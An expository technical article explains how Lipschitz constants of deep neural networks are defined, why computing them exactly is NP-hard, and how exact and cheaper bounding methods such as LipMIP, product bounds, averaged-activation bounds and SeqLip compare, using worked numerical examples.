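# Estimating Lipschitz constants of deep neural networks: accuracy, scalability and chordal sparsity

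## What is a network's Lipschitz constant?

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, any two inputs that are 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.5 apart. For a neural network, the constant therefore limits how much a small change in the input can change the output.

Most uses of the Lipschitz constant require a proven bound. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, name two such uses. One is showing that no perturbation below a certain size (the certified radius) changes a classifier's decision, and the other is showing that a feedback loop stays stable when a network acts as the controller. The constant also appears in theorems about how well a network performs on unseen data, and Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly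 Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, add certificates that a model treats similar individuals similarly. A bound that is ten times too large is still valid, but it makes the certified radius ten times smaller. Computing the exact value is NP-hard, so the practical question is how close a provable bound can come to it with a feasible amount of computation.

### Layers, weights and activations

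A feedforward network alternates two operations. It multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and then it applies a fixed scalar function, the activation, to every entry of the result. With m hidden layers and input x₀ = x, the recursion is

xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, m − 1, and f(x) = Wₘxₘ + bₘ.

The matrices Wₖ and vectors bₖ come out of training, while the designer picks the activation φ beforehand. Each entry of a hidden vector is a neuron. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

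‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ2 norm, unless the text names another.

Without activations, a network is an affine map f(x) = Wx + b. The bias cancels in f(x) − f(y), so L is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which equals the largest singular value of W, or the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so ‖W‖₂ = √45 ≈ 6.71. This is larger than any single entry of W. The largest stretch occurs along the direction (1, 1), which W sends to (3, 9).

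The activations make the problem hard, and most methods use only the range of their slopes. An activation is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph (a straight line through two of its points) has a slope between α and β. ReLU, the function max(0, t), has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its slopes range from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent has the same slope range because its derivative, 1 − tanh²(t), is 1 at t = 0 and falls toward 0 on both sides. The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) has derivative σ(1 − σ), a product of two positive numbers that sum to 1, so its slopes lie between 0 and 1/4.

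Fazlyab and colleagues state that the sigmoid's slopes lie between 0 and 1. This is valid but loose, because the slopes never exceed 1/4. In a bound that multiplies the layers' factors together, using 1 instead of 1/4 loosens the result by a factor of four per hidden layer. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) used 1/4 in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this value and confirm it numerically in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correcting earlier papers that report 1. Their table also lists Lipschitz constants above 1 for two smooth relatives of ReLU, about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish. Both functions dip before they rise, so some of their chords also have negative slope. A method that assumes slopes between 0 and 1 therefore does not cover them.

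Every feedforward network with slope-restricted activations has a finite Lipschitz constant, because it has finitely many layers and each can stretch distances by only a finite factor. Luo and colleagues point out that standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

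### The constant as the steepest slope

For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on the graph. With several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives at x, takes the place of the slope, and its spectral norm takes the place of steepness:

L = sup over x of ‖J(x)‖₂.

The straight line from x to y can be split into tiny steps. Each step changes the output by at most the norm of the local Jacobian times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest such norm times ‖x − y‖. No L smaller than this largest norm would work, because a tiny step from any x in the direction that J(x) stretches most changes the output by almost exactly ‖J(x)‖₂ times the length of the step.

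For a network, the chain rule writes the Jacobian out:

J(x) = Wₘ Dₘ(x) Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₀,

where Dₖ(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the current slopes of the activations in hidden layer k. The weights are fixed. Only the slopes move with x, and all of them move together, because the same input drives every neuron. Much of the difference between a good bound and a poor one lies in how much of this togetherness the bound keeps.

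ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian wherever the input to some neuron's ReLU is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis therefore replace the Jacobian with Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At a point x, this is the set of all limits of Jacobians at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the nearby slopes are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. The Lipschitz constant is again the largest norm, now taken over the matrices in these sets, and this holds for vector-valued functions and any choice of norms. For piecewise linear networks, Splittgerber (2026) shows in *ExLipBaB* that the constant is the largest matrix norm among the linear pieces, so the points without a derivative can be ignored.

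Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so the chain rule returns 2 at x = 0. They also prove that the weights and biases that can cause this kind of error form a set of measure zero, so a network with randomly drawn parameters avoids them with probability one.

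### A network small enough to differentiate by hand

Pauli and colleagues use a network with one input, one output and two tanh neurons. The input weights are (−1, −1), the biases of the neurons are −1 and 1, the output weights are (−1, 1) and the output bias is −0.5. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), the network computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Its graph is a single bump, and the network is handy as a yardstick because its true constant takes only a little calculus. Write d₁ and d₂ for the slopes of the two neurons. The Jacobian formula gives f′(x) = (−1)·d₁·(−1) + 1·d₂·(−1) = d₁ − d₂, that is

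f′(x) = 1/cosh²(x + 1) − 1/cosh²(x − 1).

Each of the two slopes lies between 0 and 1, so their difference could reach 1 in size only if one slope were 1 and the other 0. This cannot happen, because the inputs of the two neurons always differ by exactly 2, and tanh still has a slope of 0.07 at a distance of 2 from its centre. At x = 1 the difference is therefore 0.929 in size. As x increases past 1, the smaller slope at first falls faster than the larger one, so the difference is largest slightly above x = 1.

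To find it exactly, combine the two fractions:

f′(x) = −4 sinh(2) sinh(2x) / (cosh(2x) + cosh(2))².

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero leaves the quadratic c² − cosh(2)·c − 2 = 0, where c = cosh(2x). Its positive root is c ≈ 4.234, so the steepest points are at x ≈ ±1.061. The network's Lipschitz constant is the value of |f′(x)| at these points, about 0.9335.

Pauli and colleagues give the constant only as roughly 1, because the network stays within 0.0843 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and the cosine's steepest slope is 1. This estimate is good enough for their counterexample to a claimed bound close to zero. But two curves can lie close together and still differ in slope, and a method that returned 0.95 for this network would be right.

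### Global, local and merely sampled

The value 0.9335 is a global Lipschitz constant, meaning it holds for every pair of inputs on the real line. A local Lipschitz constant holds only for x and y within a stated region, and it can be far smaller. The small network's local constant is 0.61 between −0.5 and 0.5, near the top of the bump, and 0.07 between 3 and 4, on the flat tail. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) takes the region to be a ball around a chosen input, which suits checking whether a particular image or sensor reading is safe to perturb. Every new input then needs a new calculation, whereas a global bound needs only one, even for inputs not known in advance.

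Splittgerber warns against confusing the local Lipschitz constant with local Lipschitz continuity, the textbook property that every point has some neighbourhood on which a finite constant exists. The function x² has that property everywhere but has no global constant. The Jacobian formula for the local constant also needs the region to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Luo and colleagues state this condition, but Jordan and Dimakis write only "open set", which is too broad. For example, on the region made of the two intervals (−0.1, 0.1) and (2.99, 4), the slope of the small network never exceeds 0.13 in size, yet the output falls by about 1.49 between x = 0 and x = 3, an average slope of about 0.5 in size. The omission doesn't matter in practice, because balls, boxes and the whole space are convex.

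An upper bound is safer than the largest Jacobian norm found by sampling many points, because the sampled value can be too low but never too high. Sampling the small network at the whole numbers from −2 to 2 gives 0.929, just below the true constant. Sampling it at −3, 0 and 3 gives 0.07, which would imply that an input change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.007. Near x = 1.06, that change moves the output by 0.093. A finer grid solves this problem for a network with one input, but no grid is fine enough for the 784 pixels of a small image. CLEVER, a score from 2018, samples gradients at random and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to their maximum, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes. Fazlyab and colleagues object that this kind of sampling scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

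Samples are still useful as lower bounds. By the Jacobian formula, the norm of the Jacobian at any point where the network is differentiable is at most the Lipschitz constant, and Splittgerber starts his exact algorithm with a few such samples. If a proved upper bound (a "Lipschitz bound" for short) is only slightly above the largest sampled norm, then the true constant lies in the small range between them.

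### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient method for bounding Lipschitz constants. The method relies on a few facts about symmetric matrices, which two-by-two examples are enough to show.

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is positive semidefinite because, for v = (a, b), vᵀMv = 2a² − 2ab + 2b² = a² + b² + (a − b)². The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, even though all its entries are positive, because v = (1, −1) gives −2. A symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are non-negative. M is negative semidefinite, written M ⪯ 0, if −M is positive semidefinite. Papers on Lipschitz bounds use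 both symbols.

The link to Lipschitz constants is one line of algebra. W stretches no vector by more than L if ‖Wv‖² ≤ L²‖v‖² for all v, and this is the same as

L²I − WᵀW ⪰ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Put ρ = L² and return to the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The condition is now that the matrix with rows (ρ − 25, −20) and (−20, ρ − 25) be positive semidefinite. A condition of this kind is a linear matrix inequality (LMI): the entries depend linearly on the unknown, up to fixed constants, and the matrix as a whole has to be semidefinite. Here the two-by-two test asks for ρ ≥ 25 and (ρ − 25)² ≥ 400, hence ρ ≥ 45.

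A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. For example, "minimise ρ subject to the inequality above" is an SDP with solution ρ = 45, so L = √45 ≈ 6.71, which is again the spectral norm. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, stress that the constraint is nonlinear, as the squared term in the example shows, but convex. If two choices of the unknowns each make the matrix semidefinite, so does any weighted average of them, because vᵀMv is averaged with the same weights. In a convex problem every local minimum is global, so a solver can find the global minimum numerically. Any ρ that satisfies the constraint already gives a valid Lipschitz bound, and minimising ρ only makes the bound tighter.

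The last tool is the Schur complement, which trades a large matrix condition for a smaller one, or the reverse. Take the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), where a > 0. Completing the square gives

a·v₁² + 2b·v₁v₂ + c·v₂² = a(v₁ + (b/a)v₂)² + (c − b²/a)v₂².

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero for a suitable v₁, so the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when the Schur complement of a, c − b²/a, is ≥ 0. *Semidefinite optimization*, a chapter in the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, derives the same result for blocks instead of numbers, with C − BA⁻¹Bᵀ in place of c − b²/a.

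Suppose a layer is a single weight w and we want w² ≤ ρ, which is quadratic in w. By the Schur complement, this condition is equivalent to the matrix with rows (1, w) and (w, ρ) being positive semidefinite, and w appears only linearly in that matrix. For w = 3, the smallest admissible ρ is 9, which gives the correct Lipschitz bound, √ρ = 3. Pauli and colleagues apply the same step to whole networks whose activations have a lower slope limit of 0. When they fix the multipliers (the auxiliary variables of their SDP), the condition becomes jointly linear in the weights and L², so they can impose a Lipschitz bound during training.

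## Why can the exact constant not be computed efficiently?

In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a single affine map with a constant Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all patterns that occur for some input, so one could find it by listing these patterns and computing the norm for each.

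A network with l hidden neurons can have up to 2ˡ activation patterns, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Fewer are possible when the network has few inputs. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane in the input space. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines, and 30 lines cut the plane into at most 466 pieces, each with its own pattern. With 30 or more inputs, 30 hyperplanes can produce all of the roughly one billion patterns. For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of pieces by about nᵐᵈ, where m is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and d is the number of inputs. It also gives an algorithm that lists the pieces in roughly that time. The algorithm works through the network layer by layer, cutting each piece where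 the next layer's neurons switch and discarding the patterns that no input produces. This is feasible for a small network with two or three inputs, but not for one with 784.

### Patterns that no input produces

One way to simplify the problem is to stop asking which patterns occur. In the Jacobian formula, replace the slope matrices Dₖ(x) with diagonal matrices whose entries may be any numbers between 0 and 1, chosen independently of the input and of one another. The largest norm that results is the formal Lipschitz constant:

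max over D₁, …, Dₘ of ‖Wₘ Dₘ Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₀‖₂.

This quantity is never smaller than the true constant, because the slopes that real inputs produce are among the allowed choices. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) derive it as an upper bound in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, but don't use the name. It is still hard to compute. With the other slopes fixed, the norm is a convex function of each slope, so it is largest when that slope is 0 or 1. The search therefore runs over the same 2ˡ combinations as before. Scaman and Virmaux call a purely combinatorial search prohibitive even for small networks, and their own method tries all combinations only within a single layer of at most 20 neurons, which gives up to about a million cases.

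For the small tanh network, the derivative is d₁ − d₂. The formal constant, its largest absolute value when the two slopes vary independently, is 1, about 7% above the true 0.9335. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its slope is d₁ + d₂, and exactly one of the two neurons is on at any nonzero x, but the formal constant is 2 because its definition allows both to be on at once. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, so its true constant is 0, but its formal constant is 1. No fixed factor therefore limits how far the formal constant can exceed the true one.

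The two constants agree, for example, when the network has one hidden layer and the rows of W₀ are linearly independent. W₀x can then be any vector, so every pattern occurs for some input. Computing the constant then only requires finding the worst pattern, but even that is hard.

### One hidden layer is enough

Papers on this subject usually count layers by weight matrices, so a "two-layer" network has one hidden layer. Layer counts below refer to hidden layers only.

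A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number. They showed that an algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube.

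The connection is easy to see in a network with a single output whose output weights are all 1. Its gradient is the sum of those rows of W₀ whose neurons are on. If the vector s has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the squared length of the gradient is

‖W₀ᵀs‖² = sᵀ(W₀W₀ᵀ)s.

This is a convex quadratic function of s, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising a concave function. The possible values of s are the corners of a hypercube. Unlike in a convex problem, a corner can be better than all its neighbours and still be far from the best. The task is to pick the subset of a given set of vectors that has the longest sum.

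A graph problem gives an example small enough to write out. MAX-CUT asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, a paper on optimisation-based control, encode it in a ReLU network with one neuron per vertex and one input per edge. With a simpler output layer than theirs, the network for a triangle is

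f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂).

Each input represents an edge and enters the neurons for its two vertices with opposite signs. If both neurons are on, the input's effects cancel, and if both are off, it has no effect. If only one is on, the input adds an entry of 1 or −1 to the gradient. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between "on" vertices and "off" vertices. In a triangle this is at most 2, so L = √2. For a graph with a thousand vertices, nobody knows an efficient way to find the division that maximizes this number.

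Approximating the constant closely is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 17/16 of the largest cut. The cut corresponds to the square of the Lipschitz constant, so the limit for the constant is √(17/16), about 1.03.

### Approximation with two hidden layers

Few users of a Lipschitz bound would mind an error of 3%. With two hidden layers, the known limits are far worse.

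Jordan and Dimakis prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with d inputs to within a factor of order d¹⁻ᶜ, for any constant c > 0. The ℓ∞ constant measures a change in the input by its largest absolute entry, and the ℓ1 constant by the sum of its absolute entries. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be true) needs time exponential in the number of variables, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Froese and colleagues describe the same theorem as an NP-hardness result, which would need only P ≠ NP.

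The proof starts from another graph problem, finding the largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The network has one input per vertex. The first hidden layer clips every input to the range from −1 to 1. The second has one neuron per vertex, which is on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. The neurons of two neighbouring vertices can never be on together, so the neurons that are on always correspond to an independent set. With suitable output weights, each of these neurons adds exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the largest value of this sum is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant.

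In a graph of three vertices connected in a row, the first and third can be on together, which gives the gradient (1/2, −1, 1/2). The absolute values of its entries sum to 2, the size of the largest independent set. For a graph with d vertices, the Lipschitz constant lies between 1 and d, so an algorithm that always returns 1 is off by at most a factor of d. According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor.

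Froese and colleagues (2026) rule out efficient approximation of the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor, for the ℓ2 norm and all other ℓp norms. They begin with networks for which it is hard to tell whether the output is positive for some input, and pass that output through one more ReLU. The new network is zero everywhere if the old output is never positive, and otherwise has a bump somewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero in the first case and positive in the second. An estimate within any factor of the truth must be zero exactly when the constant is zero, so computing one would solve the hard problem. An earlier paper by members of the same group already implied NP-hardness, and the 2026 paper extends the result to networks with few inputs.

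### Few inputs and many layers

Froese and colleagues show that, even with one hidden layer, the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d. This is the usual evidence that no algorithm has a running time that is exponential in d but only a modest polynomial in the size of the network. Such an algorithm is therefore very unlikely to exist, even though a small d limits the number of pieces.

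The reduction encodes the search for a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The vertices of the graph come in k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. Every vertex has its own whole number, and the value of the c-th input selects a vertex of colour c. Small groups of neurons form spike functions. One kind of spike is positive when an input is close to the number of a vertex of its colour, and another is positive when the sum of two inputs is close to the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. The numbers come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so each sum identifies a single edge.

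There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spike functions, one per colour and one per pair of colours. They can all be positive together only if the selected vertices form a clique. One extra input shifts all the others together, so the slopes of the spikes add up along it. If the graph has a clique of the required kind, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T², and otherwise it is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, T is 6 and these bounds are 288 and 280. The network has only k + 1 inputs, however large the graph is.

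If the exponential time hypothesis holds, the same reduction shows that the running time must include the network's size raised to a power that grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs. Listing all the pieces is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 pieces with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten.

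Depth can make the problem hard even for a network with only one input. Li and colleagues use the tent function g(x) = 2·min(x, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying it n times produces a zigzag of 2ⁿ straight pieces, so 30 hidden layers of two neurons each give about a billion. They match each of the 2ⁿ intervals with one way of setting n logical variables to true or false, then add neurons that test a list of clauses, each an "or" of two variables or their negations. On each interval, the network forms a tent whose slope has absolute value 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses that the matching setting makes true.

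For two variables a and b and the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", setting both variables to true satisfies all three clauses, and every other setting satisfies two. The steepest slope is 8 × 3 = 24, and the slope on the other three intervals is 16. Computing the Lipschitz constant therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Finding this number is the MAX-2SAT problem, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate to within a factor below 22/21 unless P = NP, so the same limit applies to the Lipschitz constant.

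Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for deep networks with one input. In their construction, the early layers extract the digits of the input, and the later layers treat these digits as separate inputs. Both results require the number of layers to grow with the size of the problem. With one input and a fixed number of layers, listing the pieces takes only polynomial time.

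### Exact computation with LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis followed their negative result with LipMIP, an exact algorithm that can take exponential time. It rewrites the search for the largest gradient as a mixed-integer program, in which a solver maximises a linear function under linear constraints and some variables must be 0 or 1.

Each neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Linear constraints reproduce the forward pass through the network and tie a to the sign of the neuron's input. LipMIP therefore considers only patterns that some input in the region produces, which is why it returns the true constant and not the formal one. Further constraints reproduce the backward pass, which computes the gradient from the output towards the input. At each layer the backward pass multiplies by a weight matrix, which is a linear operation, and then by the on/off variables,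 which is not. If z is the number arriving at a neuron and its size never exceeds a known bound B, four linear inequalities are enough to express the product y = a·z:

z − B(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z + B(1 − a) and −Ba ≤ y ≤ Ba.

If a = 1, the first pair forces y = z, and if a = 0, the second pair forces y = 0. Jordan and Dimakis use separate upper and lower bounds on z, which serve the same purpose.

LipMIP requires known bounds, so it works on a bounded input region, such as a box, and computes a local Lipschitz constant. A smaller region makes the computation easier, because a neuron that stays on or off throughout the region needs no 0/1 variable. The basic version covers networks with one output under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, whose absolute values and maxima also reduce to linear constraints. An extension handles several outputs and some other norms. The ℓ2 norm does not fit this linear form because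 it involves squares. The ℓ∞ constant is an upper bound on the ℓ2 constant, but with 784 inputs it can be up to √784 = 28 times too large.

Jordan and Dimakis tested LipMIP on two small networks. The first had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Over boxes in which each pixel could differ from a given image by up to 0.1, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70. The second had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and LipMIP took 39 seconds on average over the unit cube. The solver did not have to visit all 2⁶⁰ or 2⁷⁰ possible activation patterns. But the times varied widely, which makes it risky to extrapolate to bigger networks, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. Splittgerber's ExLipBaB is a later exact algorithm that uses branch and bound.

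Exact values are useful for checking other methods. On the digit networks, the largest gradient among randomly sampled points was on average 42% below the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the constant during training on a synthetic dataset and found that it rose. Training with a penalty on the squared weights left it higher than training without any penalty, although such a penalty might be expected to keep it down. Adversarial training kept it lowest among the methods they compared. They tested one architecture on one dataset, so the ranking may not hold for others.

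A user who cannot wait for the exact answer can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound. The user can also let the 0/1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The linear program took about 0.2 seconds on the digit networks and overestimated the constant by 39%. On the synthetic networks, it took 0.03 seconds but overestimated the constant by 362%.

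### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All of these theorems concern the hardest networks of a given kind, and their proofs construct such networks, with spikes at chosen numbers or a neuron for every vertex of a graph. They do not show that a network trained on images or sensor data is equally hard. They also do not rule out efficient algorithms for special classes of networks. For input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ1 constant for one output in polynomial time by solving two linear programs per input. The triangle network above and its counterparts for all other graphs belong to this class, so their ℓ1 constants are easy to compute, although finding their ℓ2 constants means solving MAX-CUT.

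Polynomial-time methods, such as multiplying the layers' spectral norms or solving the semidefinite program LipSDP, give an upper bound for every feedforward network with slope-restricted activations. Unless P = NP, no such method can guarantee accuracy, because each must return a positive bound for some constant networks, whose true Lipschitz constant is zero. Some methods have an approximation guarantee, but it is relative to the formal constant, which can be far above the true one.

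Once a bound has been computed for a particular network, sampled slopes can still show how tight it is. In the small tanh network, the sampled slope of 0.929 is already close to the formal constant of 1.

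## How far do the cheap bounds get?

The cheapest Lipschitz bound treats every layer separately. If one function at most triples distances and the next at most doubles them, the two in sequence magnify distances by at most 6. A feedforward network is a sequence of this kind. Each weight matrix magnifies distances by at most its spectral norm, and activations such as ReLU and tanh never increase them. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

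‖Wₘ‖₂ · ‖Wₘ₋₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₀‖₂.

This is the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it in 2013 to explain why small perturbations can mislead image classifiers. For the small tanh network, W₀ is the column (−1, −1) and W₁ is the row (−1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, more than twice the true constant of 0.9335.

Software usually computes a spectral norm with the power method. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates are 5, 6.67 and 6.7077, and the true norm is 6.7082. The estimates approach the norm from below, so a proven bound needs a small added margin. The method converges faster when the largest singular value is further above the second largest.

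A convolution is a matrix multiplication, but its matrix is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by computing WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² for the layer f(v) = Wv + b. Standard training software computes such gradients automatically. Their algorithm, AutoLip, also extends the product bound to networks with branches by adding the branches' contributions where they meet. For example, the bound for a residual connection x + g(x) is 1 plus the bound for g.

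### Misaligned layers

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps its most magnified direction onto the next layer's most magnified direction. In the small network, W₀ turns any change in x into a change along (−1, −1), while W₁ most magnifies changes along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so W₁W₀ = 0, and without activations the two neurons would cancel exactly. The tanh slopes can disturb this cancellation only by shrinking the two entries separately. At most, they turn (−1, −1) into (−1, 0), which is shorter by a factor of √2 and 45 degrees away from (−1, 1). The shorter length and the misalignment each contribute a reduction by a factor of √2, which together bring the bound of 2 down to 1.

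Each layer's overestimate multiplies with the others, so an excess of 10% per layer grows to a factor of 2.6 over ten layers, and a factor of 2 per layer to 1,024. In experiments from 2018, Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer to fit a random smooth function of two variables. Because the networks have only two inputs, a grid search over the gradient comes close to the true constant. The table also lists SeqLip, the tighter method they proposed.

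| Hidden layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 6 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 9 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is 5 times the grid-search value with three hidden layers and about 1,100 times with nine. This is a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per hidden layer.

### Splitting each activation into two halves

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, recover part of this loss. They use the fact that an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 is half the identity plus half a non-expansive map, meaning a map that never increases distances. For ReLU, the split is

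ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|,

and for tanh the second half is ½(2 tanh(t) − t). In general, if a slope d lies between 0 and 1, then d = ½ + ½e, where e = 2d − 1 lies between −1 and 1.

With one hidden layer, the Jacobian W₁D₁W₀ becomes ½W₁W₀ + ½W₁E₁W₀, where E₁ is a diagonal matrix with entries between −1 and 1. Its norm is at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

½(‖W₁W₀‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₀‖₂).

The first term is the norm of the two matrices' product, so any misalignment between them lowers it. In the small network this term is 0, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which equals the formal constant.

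Each further hidden layer doubles the number of terms. With two, the bound is

¼(‖W₂W₁W₀‖₂ + ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁W₀‖₂ + ‖W₂W₁‖₂‖W₀‖₂ + ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂‖W₀‖₂).

Every activation either joins its neighbouring matrices or separates them, and the bound averages over all the combinations. Combettes and Pesquet prove that it lies between the formal constant and the product bound. They tested it on 1,000 random networks with layer widths of 8, 10, 6 and 3. As a fraction of the product bound, their bound averaged 0.67 and the formal constant averaged 0.45. The weights were random, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained networks.

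The method also covers activations with negative slopes if the identity and the non-expansive part have different weights. Swish, scaled by 10/11 so that its slope never exceeds 1, has a weight of about 0.546 on the non-expansive part. For the sine function, this weight is 1 and the identity drops out, which leaves the product bound. When all network weights are non-negative, Combettes and Pesquet show that ‖Wₘ⋯W₀‖₂, which is much simpler, is a valid bound. It is exact for ReLU networks, because large positive inputs turn on every neuron that depends on the input.

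Ten hidden layers give 1,024 products and thirty give about a billion, which is why Fazlyab and colleagues describe the cost as exponential in the number of layers. But the products share most of their factors, and a running total avoids listing them. Set S₀ = 1 and, for k = 1, …, m + 1, let

Sₖ = S₀‖Wₖ₋₁⋯W₀‖₂ + S₁‖Wₖ₋₁⋯W₁‖₂ + ⋯ + Sₖ₋₁‖Wₖ₋₁‖₂.

The bound for m hidden layers is Sₘ₊₁/2ᵐ. For ten hidden layers this takes 66 norms, and for thirty it takes 496.

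The bound is still too loose for deep networks. The full product is one of the 2ᵐ terms in the average, so the result is at least the product bound divided by 2ᵐ. For the nine-layer network in the table, that is 19,248/512 ≈ 38, more than twice the grid-search value, even if every other term were zero. The real improvement is likely to be far smaller. In the random networks, the bound fell relative to the product bound by a factor of about 0.82 per hidden layer. At that rate, the bound for nine hidden layers would be about a sixth of the product bound, which is 1,100 times the grid-search value.

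### SeqLip

SeqLip measures the misalignment between neighbouring layers directly. Scaman and Virmaux start from the singular value decomposition Wₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, in which Uₖ and Vₖ are rotations or reflections and Σₖ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. They cut the Jacobian's chain of matrices in the middle of each inner Σₖ, so that its square root goes to the hidden layer on either side. The first and last matrices have a hidden layer on only one side and keep their whole Σ. Each hidden layer then contributes the factor

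max over D of ‖Σ̃ₖVₖᵀ D Uₖ₋₁Σ̃ₖ₋₁‖₂,

where Σ̃ is either the square root or the whole matrix, and D holds freely chosen slopes between 0 and 1. The SeqLip bound is the product of these factors.

Nine hidden layers of 20 neurons have 2¹⁸⁰ on/off combinations in total, but cutting the chain and checking each layer separately leaves only about 9 million. However, the worst slopes for each layer on its own may not be the worst for the whole network. With one hidden layer there is nothing to cut, so SeqLip equals the formal constant, which is 1 for the small network.

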